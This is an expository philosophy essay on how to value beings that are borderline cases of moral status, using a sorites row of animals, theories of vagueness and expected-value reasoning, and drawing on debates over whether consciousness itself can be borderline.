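# Valuing borderline minds when moral status is a vague category

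## What moral status is and how it can be vague

A being has moral status when it matters morally for its own sake, so that others must take its interests into account. Disputes over abortion, farm animals and patients who have permanently lost consciousness are partly about who has this status. Much of the philosophical work on moral status asks which feature gives it to a being. Even if philosophers agreed on a feature, some beings might neither clearly have it nor clearly lack it, and anyone dividing help between those beings and others would want to know how valuable it is to help them.

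### Mattering for one's own sake

The most important words in the definition are "for its own sake". *The Grounds of Moral Status*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a fingernail as an example of something with no moral status. Nobody needs a reason to cut one off and throw it away, but doing the same to a being of even very low status requires a justification. There can also be reasons to treat a thing well for the sake of something else. Kant opposed cruelty to animals because he thought it might lead people to mistreat humans. This is a reason to spare a dog for the sake of humans, so it doesn't give the dog moral status.

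Clarke and Savulescu (2021), in *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status*, quote the philosopher David DeGrazia's definition, on which a being has moral status if it has interests and moral agents have obligations regarding it that rest at least partly on those interests. Philosophers disagree about what these obligations are. For a utilitarian, who judges acts by the total welfare they produce, having moral status means that one's pleasures and pains count toward the total. Others think that moral status brings reasons that the total does not always override, such as a right not to be killed for the benefit of several strangers. They often speak of "full moral status", the highest level, which they ascribe to ordinary adult humans.

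To compare the moral status of two beings, we have to hold the size of the benefit to each fixed. Otherwise, a difference in what they stand to gain can look like a difference in status. Someone may have far more reason to save a person from death than to save a rabbit, simply because the person loses more by dying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral status points out that this is compatible with the two having the same status.

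### Features that come in degrees

A status-conferring property is a feature, such as consciousness or autonomy, that gives a being moral status according to some account. Most animal ethicists regard sentience, roughly the capacity to feel, as enough for moral status. Kant chose autonomy, the capacity to set one's own ends by reasoning about what to do. Other proposals appeal to other sophisticated cognitive capacities, such as self-awareness, planning for one's future, or caring about something rather than merely wanting it.

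"Consciousness" here means phenomenal consciousness, which a being has if there is something it is like to be that being. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness*, defines it by example. The mild pain you feel when you pinch the back of your hand is a conscious state, and so are the visual sensations you have when you look around. The fine adjustments that keep a walker upright are presumably not conscious.

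All these candidates either come in degrees or rest on things that do. Autonomy is the clearest example. The philosopher Richard Arneson imagines a being that sets only a few ends in its life, each after weighing two or three simple alternatives, and it is hard to deny that an ordinary adult has more of the same capacity. In discussing Shelly Kagan's views, *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* explains that autonomy requires having preferences, choosing among them and setting ends, and that choosing requires collecting, understanding and remembering information. A being can do each of these things slightly better or worse.

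Some features that seem all-or-nothing also depend on having enough of something that comes in degrees. John Rawls, for example, based the equality of persons on "moral personality", which a being either has or lacks. But having it requires a sufficient amount of two capacities, one for a sense of justice and one for a conception of the good, so the question of how much is sufficient arises again.

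Consciousness is the hard case, because many people feel that an experience must be either there or not there. Schwitzgebel compares it to baldness, which is a category but depends on things that vary by degree, namely how many hairs a man has and perhaps how long and thick they are. He argues that most scientific theories give consciousness a similar basis. Global workspace theories, for example, hold that a state is conscious when its information is widely available across the brain, which leaves open how widely. Jellyfish and snails have decentralized nervous systems but still use neural signals to coordinate the movement of the whole body, and the theory gives no sharp line at which such coordination counts as a workspace. Other theories tie consciousness to flexible learning, which raises the questions of how flexible the learning must be and how long a memory trace must last.

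A graded basis makes unclear cases of consciousness likely enough to be worth planning for, but it does not prove that they exist. Consciousness might switch on much as water cools by degrees and then suddenly freezes. Several philosophers reject half-present experience outright, often arguing that nobody can conceive of it. Unclear cases of autonomy and sophisticated cognition, however, are hard to avoid.

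### A row of animals

A term is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases. A borderline case is a thing to which the term neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply, even for someone who knows all the underlying facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of a boy whose mother cannot tell by looking whether he is obese. She calculates his body mass index and, if she is still unsure, checks a weight-for-height chart. As long as some such method would settle the question, the boy is borderline only relative to the methods she has tried so far. He is an absolute borderline case if no possible inquiry would settle it, and "borderline case" always has this stronger sense here. The entry's examples also include the question of when a fertilized egg develops into a person.

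The standard way to show vagueness is to line up cases that differ by small steps. For example, a row of a thousand animals could start with a sea sponge and end with a dog, with each animal's nervous system (or, near the start, something less than one) differing only slightly from its neighbour's. Most of the animals would have to be imaginary, but that doesn't affect the example. Schwitzgebel treats sponges as clearly not conscious and dogs as clearly conscious, with unclear cases in between. He leaves open whether the unclear range is narrow, covering perhaps only jellyfish and their relatives, or extends all the way up to lizards.

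A row like this is a sorites series. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), a series needs an ordering along a dimension that decides whether the word applies, neighbours that differ only incrementally, and a word that is true of one end and false of the other. The name comes from the Greek for "heap". Eubulides, in the fourth century BC, usually gets the credit for the original puzzle about how many grains make one. For the animals the puzzle goes:

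1. Animal 1 is not conscious.
2. For every number *k* from 1 to 999, if animal *k* is not conscious, then animal *k* + 1 is not conscious.
3. Therefore animal 1,000, the dog, is not conscious.

The conclusion is false and the first premise is true, so the second premise seems to be false. But it looked true, because such a small step hardly seems able to make the difference between a creature with an inner life and one without. In standard logic, denying it means accepting that for some *k*, animal *k* is not conscious and animal *k* + 1 is. That seems to be the sharp line that the word "conscious" was not supposed to have. The same kind of argument, started from the dog and run in the other direction, "proves" just as easily that the sponge is conscious.

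The same argument works with "has moral status" in place of "conscious", and with words for right and wrong. Williams's *Indeterminate Oughts* mentions a series of cases in which slightly more blood is taken from a person each time. One more drop never seems to make the difference between acting permissibly and acting wrongly, yet taking a large enough amount is clearly wrong.

No sharp boundaries separate the clearly not conscious, borderline and clearly conscious parts of the row. Similarly, twilight lies between day and night, but nobody can say exactly when it begins. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness, though a few think it is an illusion. It means that "clear case" is itself a somewhat vague label, but the dog is still a clear case.

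### Sharpenings

One can always make a vague word exact by stipulation. Mahtani (2018), in *Vagueness*, uses the example of "tall", applied to the male undergraduates of one university. A line at either 177.2 cm or 177.3 cm would fit what everyone already agrees about who is tall. A line at 100 cm would not, since a male undergraduate of that height is obviously not tall. Each acceptable way of making the word exact is a sharpening (Mahtani's term is "admissible precisification").

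One sharpening of "conscious" might put the line between animals 400 and 401 in the row, and another between 401 and 402, but every sharpening must count the dog as conscious and the sponge as not conscious. Sharpenings must also respect the order of the row, so if animal 450 counts as conscious on one sharpening, animal 451 does too. Each sharpening must classify two animals the same way if they are alike in every relevant respect. A borderline animal is one that counts as conscious on some sharpenings and not on others.

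Adopting a sharpening means choosing a more precise meaning for a word. Deciding that "child" will mean anyone under eighteen may be useful, but it doesn't reveal where childhood ends.

### Theories of the middle

Suppose that animal 450 is in the unclear stretch, so it is a borderline case of consciousness. Philosophers have given at least five kinds of account of the sentence "animal 450 is conscious".

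- Epistemicists hold that "conscious" has a sharp boundary, so that the sentence is simply true or simply false. Nobody can know which, because the boundary depends on the whole pattern of how speakers use the word, and no one can survey that pattern or work out what line it fixes.
- Gap theorists hold that the sentence is neither true nor false. Derek Parfit suggested that some moral questions may have no answer in the way that "Is he bald?" sometimes has none.
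- Glut theorists hold that the sentence is both true and false. They revise logic so that a contradiction of this sort does not imply every other claim whatever.
- Degree theorists give the sentence a degree of truth, a number between 0 (completely false) and 1 (completely true), so that it might be true to degree 0.6. The number climbs a little at a time on the way to the dog, and no single step has to carry the whole change.
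- Supervaluationists look at all the admissible sharpenings and call a sentence true if it is true on every one, false if it is false on every one. "Animal 450 is conscious" is then neither, although "animal 450 is conscious or it is not" comes out true.

The last answer overlaps with the gap theory because it is one way of getting gaps. On every answer except the epistemicists', it is indeterminate whether animal 450 is conscious, that is, the facts and the meaning of the word "conscious" do not settle the question. Epistemicists hold that the question has a settled answer but that we cannot know it.

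None of these theories has won general acceptance, and each has an awkward consequence. Epistemicists keep standard logic but have to explain how a word that people made up, without ever stipulating a cut-off, came to have one that is precise to a single neuron. Supervaluationists must accept that some animal in the row is the first conscious one, but deny that any particular animal is determinately the first. Degree theorists need a reason for assigning a value of 0.6 rather than 0.61. Glut theorists ask people to accept contradictions, which most Western philosophers reject.

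### Two questions and one treatment

The lack of an exact boundary matters more for moral status than for "tall", because a being on one side of the line has a claim on others and a being on the other side has none, or a much weaker one. How much should an agent value a being that is a borderline case of having moral status, and can anyone state that value before drawing the boundary? Williams argues that whether the boundary has to come first depends on the exact wording of the rule that assigns the value, even though the value of helping a being appears to depend on whether the being counts.

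He uses a deliberately artificial example in which the value of an outcome, for a bower bird, is the number of blue objects in it. The bird can peck right to create one more blue object, peck left to create two borderline blue objects, or do nothing.

The same choice arises with minds. An agent has one treatment for an injury and can give it to one clearly conscious animal, divide it between two smaller animals that are borderline cases of consciousness, or give it to nobody. This example assumes that consciousness confers moral status and, for now, that an animal either has moral status or does not, though on some accounts status comes in degrees. Relieving each animal's injury is worth 10 if that animal has moral status and 0 if it does not.

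| Whom the agent treats | Value if the borderline animals count | Value if they do not count |
|---|---|---|
| The clearly conscious animal | 10 | 10 |
| The two borderline animals | 20 | 0 |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |

The injury sets off the same signals and the same flinching in all three animals. The clearly conscious animal is in pain, but it is indeterminate whether the other two are. Those two are alike in every relevant respect, so every sharpening of "conscious" that includes one includes the other, and the middle row can come to 20 or 0 but never 10. None of the animals has an owner or young whose interests might affect the choice. The option of treating nobody provides a zero to measure from and lets us ask whether relieving the borderline pair is better than wasting the treatment. The agent already knows everything about the animals' nervous systems and behaviour, so another test would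 not help.

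## Telling ignorance from vagueness

The agent with the single treatment is in doubt only because of vagueness. Someone making a real decision usually has other doubts. She may not know how a snail's nervous system works, or whether moral status depends on consciousness. Research could reduce the first doubt, and moral argument might reduce the second. Neither seems likely to help with an animal that is still borderline once all the facts are known.

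### Three kinds of doubt

Williams uses a promise to show how ignorance differs from vagueness. At a party you told Mary something about voting for her in an election, and you have since learned that her rival Fred has much better policies. You might be ignorant of whether you promised because you can't remember what you said. Or you might remember exactly what you said, but it is vague whether you promised, because your words were ambiguous and you were neither clearly too drunk to make a promise nor clearly sober enough. A recording of the conversation would help in the first case but not in the second.

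His example of moral uncertainty is Alpha, who enters a virtual-reality simulation of her perfect life. You may know exactly what will happen to her and still not know whether it is good for her, because you don't know how much it matters that her companions are part of the program.

You can separate the three doubts about a being's moral status by imagining that you learn two things in turn. If a complete description of the being's body and behaviour would settle whether it has moral status, your doubt came from ignorance of its properties. If you could answer only after also learning which feature confers moral status, your doubt was about morality. Any doubt that remains after both steps comes from vagueness. A fish whose nervous system nobody has studied may raise only the doubt about properties. A mouse that feels pain but sets no ends of its own raises a moral doubt for anyone unsure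 whether moral status depends on sentience or on Kant's autonomy. Animal 450 remains in doubt after both steps, if consciousness has borderline cases at all. In practice nobody has the complete description, so you have to guess what it would settle, and one animal can raise all three doubts at once.

Another test is whether it makes sense to wonder about the answer. Williams points out that people who are uncertain in the ordinary way can wonder, look for evidence, and hope for or fear a particular answer. These responses seem out of place once you know that there is no fact to find. Gamester (2025) makes a related point in *Expressivism and Moral Vagueness*. He doesn't know how much cash is in his wallet, but he is confident that the amount isn't vague. He suggests that to think a question is vague, you must also think that inquiry cannot resolve it.

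The wondering test works better for colours than for morals. Schoenfield (2016), in *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness*, describes Kidd's Orange Red, an apple that is borderline red. Even an apple connoisseur won't lie awake over whether it is really red. But people do lie awake over whether some act is permissible, even when the act may be a borderline case. Some may not realize that it is borderline. Others may realize this and still feel that there must be an answer, as epistemicists think there is.

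### Vagueness as a kind of ignorance

If epistemicists are right, an agent who is unsure whether animal 450 is conscious is simply uncertain. Williams says it is then unclear why it should matter whether her uncertainty comes from a vague word or from, say, unreliable testimony.

This would make the choice between the injured animals much easier, because the agent could put a value on helping the borderline pair without finding the boundary. The orthodox response to uncertainty, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, is to maximize expected utility. The agent multiplies the value of each possible result by her credence in it (her confidence, as a number from 0 to 1), adds up the products, and picks the option with the highest total. Suppose her credence that the pair are conscious is 0.6. Treating them has an expected value of 0.6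 × 20 + 0.4 × 0 = 12, which is more than the 10 from treating the clearly conscious animal. If her credence is 0.4, treating the pair has an expected value of only 8, so she should treat the clearly conscious animal.

If the pair are in fact not conscious, in one sense she ought to treat the clearly conscious animal, whatever her credence that they are conscious. Philosophers call this the objective ought. The decision ought is what it is reasonable for her to do given what she knows, and maximizing expected value is a theory of the decision ought.

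It is less clear where a number like 0.6 could come from. Credences normally respond to evidence, and this agent already has all the evidence about the animals. She can reasonably be more confident about animals nearer the dog's end of the row, but this ranks the borderline animals without giving any of them a number.

Epistemicists also have to explain why someone who knows every fact about the animals cannot find the boundary. The best-known explanation, Timothy Williamson's, relies on a condition called safety, on which you know something only if you were in no real danger of being wrong. Suppose that "conscious" applies from animal 450 upward, and that someone believes this. If other speakers had used the word very slightly differently, its meaning would have shifted slightly, and it would have applied only from animal 452 upward. She would have formed her belief in the same way and put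 it in the same words, but she would have been wrong. So she doesn't know where the boundary is, though she is right about it. In *Reply to Yli-Vakkuri*, Williamson stresses that the animals themselves are the same in both situations. Only the meaning of the word differs, and the difference is too small for native speakers to detect.

Many people find boundaries of this kind preposterous. MacFarlane (2019) wants to reject them, but warns in *How to Resist Epistemicism* that several rival theories are also committed to boundaries in meaning that nobody can know. A gap theorist, for instance, seems to need a last animal of which "conscious" is false and a first of which it is neither true nor false.

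Dunaway's (2017) *Ethical Vagueness and Practical Reasoning* asks how to reason when it is vague what one ought to do. He argues that everyone faces this question because ethical vagueness is inescapable. One attractive answer he outlines is to maximize expected moral value, as one would under uncertainty. This gives definite advice, but he argues that the advice depends on which theory of vagueness is true. Epistemicists can have a middling credence that the pair are conscious. Gap theorists think it is not true that the pair are conscious, and Williams argues that gap theorists should therefore have no confidence at all that they are. The possible 20 would then add nothing to the expected value, and the clearly conscious animal would get the treatment.

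### Is the uncertainty factual or moral?

Even an epistemicist has to decide whether she is uncertain about facts or about morality. Williams treats the two very differently. If you don't know whether pressing a button will give everyone a headache or put good food on the table, he thinks you should weigh the two outcomes by how likely they are. But he thinks you should set aside your uncertainty about how valuable an outcome is, and maximize your expectation of what is actually valuable.

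He shows why this matters with a rule that gives an outcome a value of 1 if it has some feature D and 0 otherwise. An agent can either bring about a borderline case of D or choose an act with an expected value of 0.8. Her credence that the borderline outcome has D is 0.5.

- If her uncertainty is factual, the borderline outcome has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. That is less than 0.8, so she knows she should choose the other act.
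- If her uncertainty is normative (that is, about morality), the borderline outcome has an expected value of either 1 or 0, and she doesn't know which. It is better than 0.8 in one case and worse in the other, so she cannot tell what to do.

Williams gives one reason to read the agent's ignorance as moral and another to read it as factual. The agent may have a full description of the outcome and still not know what it is worth. She seems not to know the correct way of assigning values to outcomes, and that is moral ignorance. On the other hand, she knows the moral rule and doesn't know only whether it applies, which looks like ignorance of a fact. Williams leans toward the factual reading but knows of no compelling argument for it.

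Whether an agent's uncertainty about moral status is factual or moral may depend on which account of moral status one accepts. If the rule is that conscious beings count, an agent who is unsure about animal 450 knows the rule but not whether the animal satisfies it, so her uncertainty looks factual. If the rule is that a being counts once it has enough autonomy, she may know exactly how much autonomy the animal has and be unsure only how much is enough. That looks much more like moral uncertainty.

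Some would not set moral uncertainty aside. If an agent may average over moral views as she averages over facts, the borderline outcome is worth 0.5 on both readings. However, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, it is unclear how, if at all, to extend expected utility to moral uncertainty. Horton and Ross write in *Evaluative Uncertainty and Permissible Preference* that the dominant views cannot handle an agent with some credence in a theory on which values are indeterminate.

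### Moral words that don't shift

Williamson's explanation works only if small changes in how people use a vague word change what it refers to. The reference of moral words seems more stable than that. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons argued for this with a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth. On Earth, people's use of "permissible" tracks some property to do with the consequences of acts. On Twin Earth, it tracks whether acts accord with Kant's categorical imperative, roughly the demand to act only on principles that everyone could follow. In both places people use the word to guide action and to praise and blame. A visitor from Earth would conclude that Twin Earthlings disagree with us about what is permissible, not that they are talking about something else. If she is right, "permissible" refers to the same thing on both planets, despite a large difference in use.

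A word's meaning might be able to shift a little but not a lot. Williams compares this to a stone sitting loosely in a hollow, which can move by millimetres but not by metres. He doesn't think this possibility saves Williamson's view, because the visitor would react the same way if Twin Earthlings differed from us only about borderline cases.

Schoenfield develops the point with a story. Cheryl, who is pregnant, and her partner are agonizing over whether an abortion at 150 days is permissible when a linguistic anthropologist gives them survey data on how their community uses the word "permissible". After analysing the data all night, they have worked out that the usage fits only those meanings on which the abortion is permissible, and they are relieved. On Williamson's account, this method would work in principle, though it would be extremely difficult. Yet it seems an absurd way to settle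 a moral question, especially for a moral realist, who thinks that moral facts don't depend on how anyone thinks or talks. Williamson can't avoid the problem by giving up realism, since according to *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) his 2025 book defends it. Gamester notes that expressivists, who take moral judgements to express attitudes such as disapproval, should also be wary of Williamson's account, because they often argue for their own view from the stability of moral words.

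Epistemicists seem to face this problem whenever who counts morally depends on a vague word, even one like "conscious" that is not a moral word. In the case of the injured animals, suppose the agent learned from a survey that English speakers use "conscious" just liberally enough to include the borderline pair. It would be strange to take the treatment away from the clearly conscious animal for that reason.

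Some philosophers think Williamson's account survives. Hawthorne argues in *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism* (2022) that several recent arguments against it fail, and Domosławski defends in a doctoral thesis (2022) an epistemicist theory of how words, including moral words, get their reference. Wen accepts that moral words shift in meaning with use and argues that this is compatible with a minimal form of moral realism.

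A realist could instead keep the sharp boundaries but deny that they shift. Dougherty explains in *Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics* that a moral word might refer to one precise property that stands out from its neighbours as part of the deep structure of the world. Its reference would then be stable, though the exact boundary could still be unknown. Schoenfield replies that this makes the doubt mere ignorance. We don't know how many stars there are either, and nobody calls that vagueness. But this objection doesn't stop the agent with the treatment from using expected value, as long as there is a fact about whether the pair count.

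Dougherty describes two other problems with a sharp boundary that are harder to accept. He imagines having to end the life of either a developing human or a cat. If the boundary is sharp, there are two embryos that differ microscopically, and it is permissible to end the life of the earlier one to save the cat but wrong to end the life of the later one. Anyone who accepts this may have to care less about the difference between permissible and wrong. There would also be moral facts that nobody could know, and some philosophers think moral facts must be knowable because they have to guide action.

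### The small bonus

Ruth Chang's objection concerns how hard choices feel and what would make them easier. Williams, in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, explains it by first describing a tie. You have chosen a charity and only have to decide whether to pay by Visa or Mastercard. If Visa offers to add 0.5% to your donation, you should obviously use Visa. Now suppose you owe an acquaintance money, but your home village has an urgent need that you can meet only by not repaying the debt. If this is a hard choice, adding 0.5% to the donation leaves it just as hard.

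Chang thinks that in a hard choice you may take either option. On the expected-value model, you may do so only if the two options have exactly the same expected value, and then adding the smallest bonus to one should mean you have to choose it. In hard choices a small bonus doesn't have that effect, so they don't seem to be cases of ordinary uncertainty about which option is better. Chang thinks the options are instead "on a par", which is different from being equally good.

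Her examples involve conflicts between values, but Williams finds the same pattern in cases where the only difficulty is indeterminacy. In one of his cases, Alpha is about to enter a cabinet that will scramble her mind and body until it is indeterminate whether Omega, the person who steps out, is her. A broker offers Alpha a holiday now in return for hard labour by Omega later. She would be trading her own labour for the holiday if she is Omega, and someone else's if she is not. Williams thinks that slightly improving one option in such a choice does not remove the difficulty.

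With a credence of 0.5, treating the pair and treating the clearly conscious animal tie, each with an expected value of 10. Suppose that treating the pair would also spare a clearly conscious mouse a brief itch, which is worth 0.01. Treating the pair would then have an expected value of 10.01, so the agent must treat them, though it is odd that an itch could settle the question.

A defender of expected value can answer that exact ties are rare. Unless the agent's credence is exactly 0.5, one option was better, and she was mistaken to think that she could choose either. This contradicts how the choice seems to her, but Williams allows that a theory of how people should choose may do that. The defender could also represent the agent's confidence by a range instead of a single number. If the range is 0.3 to 0.7, the pair's expected value runs from 6 to 14. The itch shifts this to between 6.01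 and 14.01, which still includes values above and below 10. This fits Chang's observation, but it gives up the definite advice that made the model attractive, and Williams reports no consensus on how to decide with such ranges.

### Putting the indeterminacy in the world

Williams thinks the most promising way to treat vagueness as ordinary uncertainty is to give up Williamson's theory. He and Elizabeth Barnes have developed an account on which indeterminacy is a basic feature of the world that would remain even if we knew everything and spoke a perfect language. Barnes and Ross Cameron apply the account to the future. It may be indeterminate today whether flooding will halt the trains tomorrow, but they think ordinary uncertainty is still the right attitude.

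An agent could then have a credence of 0.5 that animal 450 is conscious and calculate expected values as before. The account does not depend on words shifting their reference, so Moral Twin Earth does not threaten it. The account also fits Schoenfield's conclusion that moral realists should locate moral vagueness in the world. It does not by itself answer Chang, because a single credence of 0.5 still produces ties that an itch can break.

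*How Barnes and Williams have failed to present an intelligible ontic theory* (2015) objects that the possible worlds in this account are only sets of sentences, so someone who thinks all vagueness is in language could accept everything in it. Williams worries that it is hard to explain how Barnes and Cameron's version differs from epistemicism. One way to distinguish indeterminacy from hidden facts is to say that it calls for an attitude other than ordinary uncertainty, but Barnes and Cameron cannot say this.

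The trains also differ from the animals in that we will find out tomorrow whether the trains ran, so it makes sense to wonder about it today and even to bet on it, whereas no later event will show whether animal 450 was conscious.

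## Checking whether consciousness has borderline cases

So far, we have only assumed that animal 450 is a borderline case of consciousness. If consciousness has no borderline cases, the animal either is conscious or isn't, and the agent doesn't know which. If there are only a few borderline cases, such as some odd species between sponges and dogs, they would seldom affect a decision. But some philosophers argue that nothing settles whether birds, fish or insects are conscious. If they are right, unclear moral status would be normal among animals, because consciousness is the feature people most often cite as the ground of moral status.

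### Four possible answers

Schwitzgebel argues for borderline cases by elimination. He points out that there are only four kinds of answer to the question of which things are conscious:

1. Nothing is conscious (eliminativism).
2. Everything is conscious, including electrons (panpsychism).
3. Some things are conscious and others are not, with a sharp line between them.
4. Some things are conscious, some are not, and some are borderline cases.

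He assumes that consciousness depends on ordinary biological or functional processes, and he thinks that anyone who agrees should choose the fourth answer.

The first two answers conflict with common sense, but Schwitzgebel doesn't rely on this, because he thinks any true theory of consciousness will conflict with common sense somewhere. His main objection is that they only postpone the choice between a sharp line and borderline cases. A panpsychist who thinks every electron is conscious must still say which combinations of particles are. Unless every scattered collection of particles has an experience of its own, some combinations are conscious and others aren't, and the boundary between them is either sharp or vague. Eliminativists often reject consciousness because they think the idea contains a mistake, for instance that experience is immaterial. But they will still want a word for whatever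 real property people have when in pain and lack in dreamless sleep, and the boundary of that property is also either sharp or vague.

One could defend a sharp line by saying that consciousness starts as suddenly as water freezes. Schwitzgebel notes that even freezing takes a moment, so a perfectly sharp transition would have to be sharper than the brain processes behind it. He also asks what else changes at the transition, since many properties of water change together when it freezes. If consciousness began like this, we would expect memory, attention and behaviour to change together too. People have experiences in dreams and sometimes under general anaesthesia, so consciousness doesn't start at waking, even though waking looks like such a change. There is also no evidence of a moment in fetal development, or a gap in the animal kingdom, where a whole set of abilities appears at once. If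 consciousness instead switched on while almost everything else stayed the same, it would make hardly any difference to what an animal does, and the usual evidence for it would not reveal when it was present.

Schwitzgebel calls the other version of the sharp line the Luminous Penny View. Having one penny is sharply different from having no money, though a penny buys almost nothing. Similarly, perhaps a sea anemone has a tiny amount of consciousness, a barely felt impulse to withdraw, and slightly simpler creatures have none. We would then not expect big changes at the line. Schwitzgebel objects that it is hard to say which animals have so little consciousness. Lizards see well, so if they are conscious at all, it would be odd for their whole visual experience to be a tiny grey dot. Ants and snails also sense far more than that. The creatures simple enough to have only the simplest possible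 experience would be so simple that the view is nearly panpsychism.

This is the weaker part of his argument because it assumes that if an animal experiences anything, it experiences roughly as much as it can detect. People detect a good deal without experiencing it. On the standard view, which Schwitzgebel himself reports, a picture flashed for 30 milliseconds and then masked can affect what people do later even though they never consciously see it. Similarly, a lizard might experience very little even if it detects a great deal.

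Schwitzgebel claims that borderline consciousness probably occurs somewhere, but he doesn't commit to any particular case. If consciousness requires flexible learning of the kind that bees have and sea hares apparently lack, land snails might be borderline. If it requires sophisticated representations of oneself, social mammals and birds might be. Human fetuses and people going under anaesthetic may pass through a borderline stage. A conscious person may also have borderline states, for example when a picture appears for longer than 30 milliseconds but less than the 200 that usually make it visible. In a later blog post, *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness*, he adds artificial systems in which information reaches some but not all of the other processes.

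### Whether anyone can conceive of a borderline experience

The main objection is that a half-present experience seems impossible to imagine. If you try to imagine being animal 450, you may imagine a dim, confused flicker of feeling, which is already an experience, or else a blank. Simon, in *Vagueness and Zombies* (2017), compares asking whether someone is conscious to asking whether a light is on. A light may be very dim, but if it shines at all, it is on. Michael Antony calls this feeling the intuition of sharpness.

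Schwitzgebel feels the intuition that consciousness can't have borderline cases, but he thinks it depends on a test that no borderline state could pass. We imagine an experience by imagining what it is like, and a borderline state isn't determinately like anything. He compares this to looking at a crowd through a filter that shows only people who are definitely bald. The filter would hide any borderline bald people, so failing to see them doesn't show that there are none. The idea of a borderline experience also contains no contradiction, unlike the idea of a four-sided triangle. Mathematicians and physicists use imaginary numbers, even though a child first hearing of them may object that nobody can picture 3*i* sheep.

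This removes an objection but doesn't explain what a borderline state is. Schwitzgebel admits this and says that a finished theory of consciousness would help. If we knew which sizes of global workspace were clearly large enough for consciousness and which were clearly too small, we could study the ones in between.

Antony gives a more careful version of the objection. He argues that to grasp a vague concept properly, one must be able to conceive of a series of cases that runs gradually from things that clearly fall outside it to things that clearly fall under it. For "bald", we imagine men with less and less hair. "Conscious" seems to have no counterpart to hair. Having a point of view can't be the counterpart, because anything with a point of view is already conscious. The amount of brain activity can't be either, because the ordinary concept of consciousness doesn't include any theory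 of what consciousness depends on. Simon replies that someone might hold that a conscious being must, by definition, have a certain functional complexity, which could vary as hair does.

Schwitzgebel replies to Antony that we may not have fully grasped the concept of consciousness. In 1500, people might have thought that metals could lie anywhere between lead and gold, while nothing could lie between living and dead. The truth turned out to be closer to the reverse, though the words had referred to something real all along. Antony himself suggests that the concept of consciousness might become graded as science advances.

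Simon's own argument relies on what he calls the Positive Characterization Thesis, his claim that every borderline case has a description that would show a sufficiently competent speaker why it is borderline, without simply stating that it is. For "tall", "5 feet 10 inches" is such a description in a room of ordinary-sized European men. He then turns to philosophical zombies, which are beings physically identical to us that have no experiences. Many philosophers think that zombies are conceivable, even if they are impossible. If so, no purely physical or functional description of a creature can show, even to a perfect speaker, that it is not definitely a zombie. But a description that showed why a creature was a borderline case of consciousness would also show that it was not definitely a zombie. So no physical or functional description can show why a case is borderline, whether the case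 is someone falling asleep or a signal that only just fails to reach the whole brain. Simon argues that descriptions in terms of experience don't work either, because some amount to calling the case borderline and others rely on another word whose borderline cases need the same explanation. He concludes that "phenomenally conscious" has no borderline cases.

The conclusion is awkward for materialists, who think minds are wholly physical. Simon points out that the leading physical and functional analyses of consciousness use vague terms, so if he is right, they are at best approximately correct. Schwitzgebel replies that Simon, like Antony, concludes too quickly from our failure to describe borderline cases that there are none. Much depends on the Positive Characterization Thesis, which Simon supports with the idea that competent speakers can be sensitive to vagueness. This is plausible for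 "tall" but less so for a word that refers to a natural property whose workings its users don't understand, because the property could have borderline cases that nothing in their use of the word would reveal.

Michael Tye (2021) tries to reconcile the two sides of the dispute. He thinks that if consciousness is a physical property, it must be vague, because every physical property it could be comes in degrees. But he also thinks it can't be vague, because we can't conceive of borderline cases. He proposes that the smallest constituents of matter all have a basic property, consciousness\*, which has sharp boundaries. A larger thing gets consciousness\* from its parts when they form representations that are "poised" to guide action and deliberation. Rocks contain no such representations, so they are not conscious.

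It can still be vague whether a representation is poised. Schwitzgebel takes Tye to allow that it may therefore be indeterminate whether an animal is conscious, in which case animal 450 would still be a borderline case. David Papineau, reviewing Tye's book *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, instead takes Tye to mean that a whole either gets consciousness\* or doesn't. Papineau objects that it would then be arbitrary which borderline arrangements get it, and Tye makes the same objection to ordinary physicalism.

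Papineau thinks Tye should have accepted that consciousness is vague. Many people in the nineteenth century would have said that nothing could be half alive, because a thing either has a vital force or lacks it. We no longer believe in vital forces, and we accept viruses as borderline cases of life. The intuition that consciousness has no borderline cases might similarly come from an unacknowledged belief that experience is non-physical. Papineau also suggests why borderline experiences are hard to imagine. Imagining an experience from the inside means putting oneself into a conscious state that resembles it, so an attempt to imagine a borderline experience would be, at best, borderline conscious itself.

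According to Papineau's review, Geoffrey Hall explores how vagueness in consciousness might carry over to our knowledge of it, so that nobody could definitely know that a given state was borderline. If so, we should expect no recognised examples whether or not borderline cases exist, and the lack of them is poor evidence against borderline cases. The case for borderline consciousness then depends mostly on whether consciousness has a graded physical basis, as nearly all materialist theories imply.

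### Mild and radical indeterminacy

In *Materialism and the Moral Status of Animals*, Birch (2022) accepts that such borderline cases could exist but thinks they would cause little trouble. Evolution works in tiny steps, so there were presumably once animals that neither clearly had nor clearly lacked a neocortex, the layered outer part of the brain. Those animals may all be extinct, and every living mammal definitely has a neocortex. Birch also expects scientists to identify consciousness with a natural kind, a grouping that follows real divisions in nature. If most animals turned out to be borderline cases of some supposed kind, that would be a reason to doubt it was a natural kind and to look for a better one. He calls this indeterminacy "mild" because he hopes it affects only a small fraction of species.

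This hope is reasonable but not yet confirmed. Schwitzgebel thinks the capacities of animals form something close to a continuum, and he allows that the unclear range may be wide. Even a small fraction of species could also include a very large number of animals.

Birch is more worried about what he calls radical indeterminacy, which has a different source. Papineau illustrates it with the traditional Inuit word for whale oil. Traders introduced a petroleum product that looked and worked just like whale oil. The word applied to this product if it meant anything with the right appearance and use, but not if it meant a substance with a certain biological or chemical make-up. Probably nothing in how people had used the word settled which it meant. The indeterminacy arose because the word had two candidate meanings that had always applied to the same things until then, not because the product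 lay partway along a scale, as a man with thinning hair does.

Even if Simon's argument succeeds, "conscious" could still be indeterminate. He distinguishes vagueness from indeterminacy in general, and says that even if nothing settled how "plus" applies, as Saul Kripke's work suggests, we wouldn't call "plus" vague. His own argument relies on the lack of connections between physical words and "conscious", and he mentions that this lack led Papineau to conclude that "conscious" is indeterminate.

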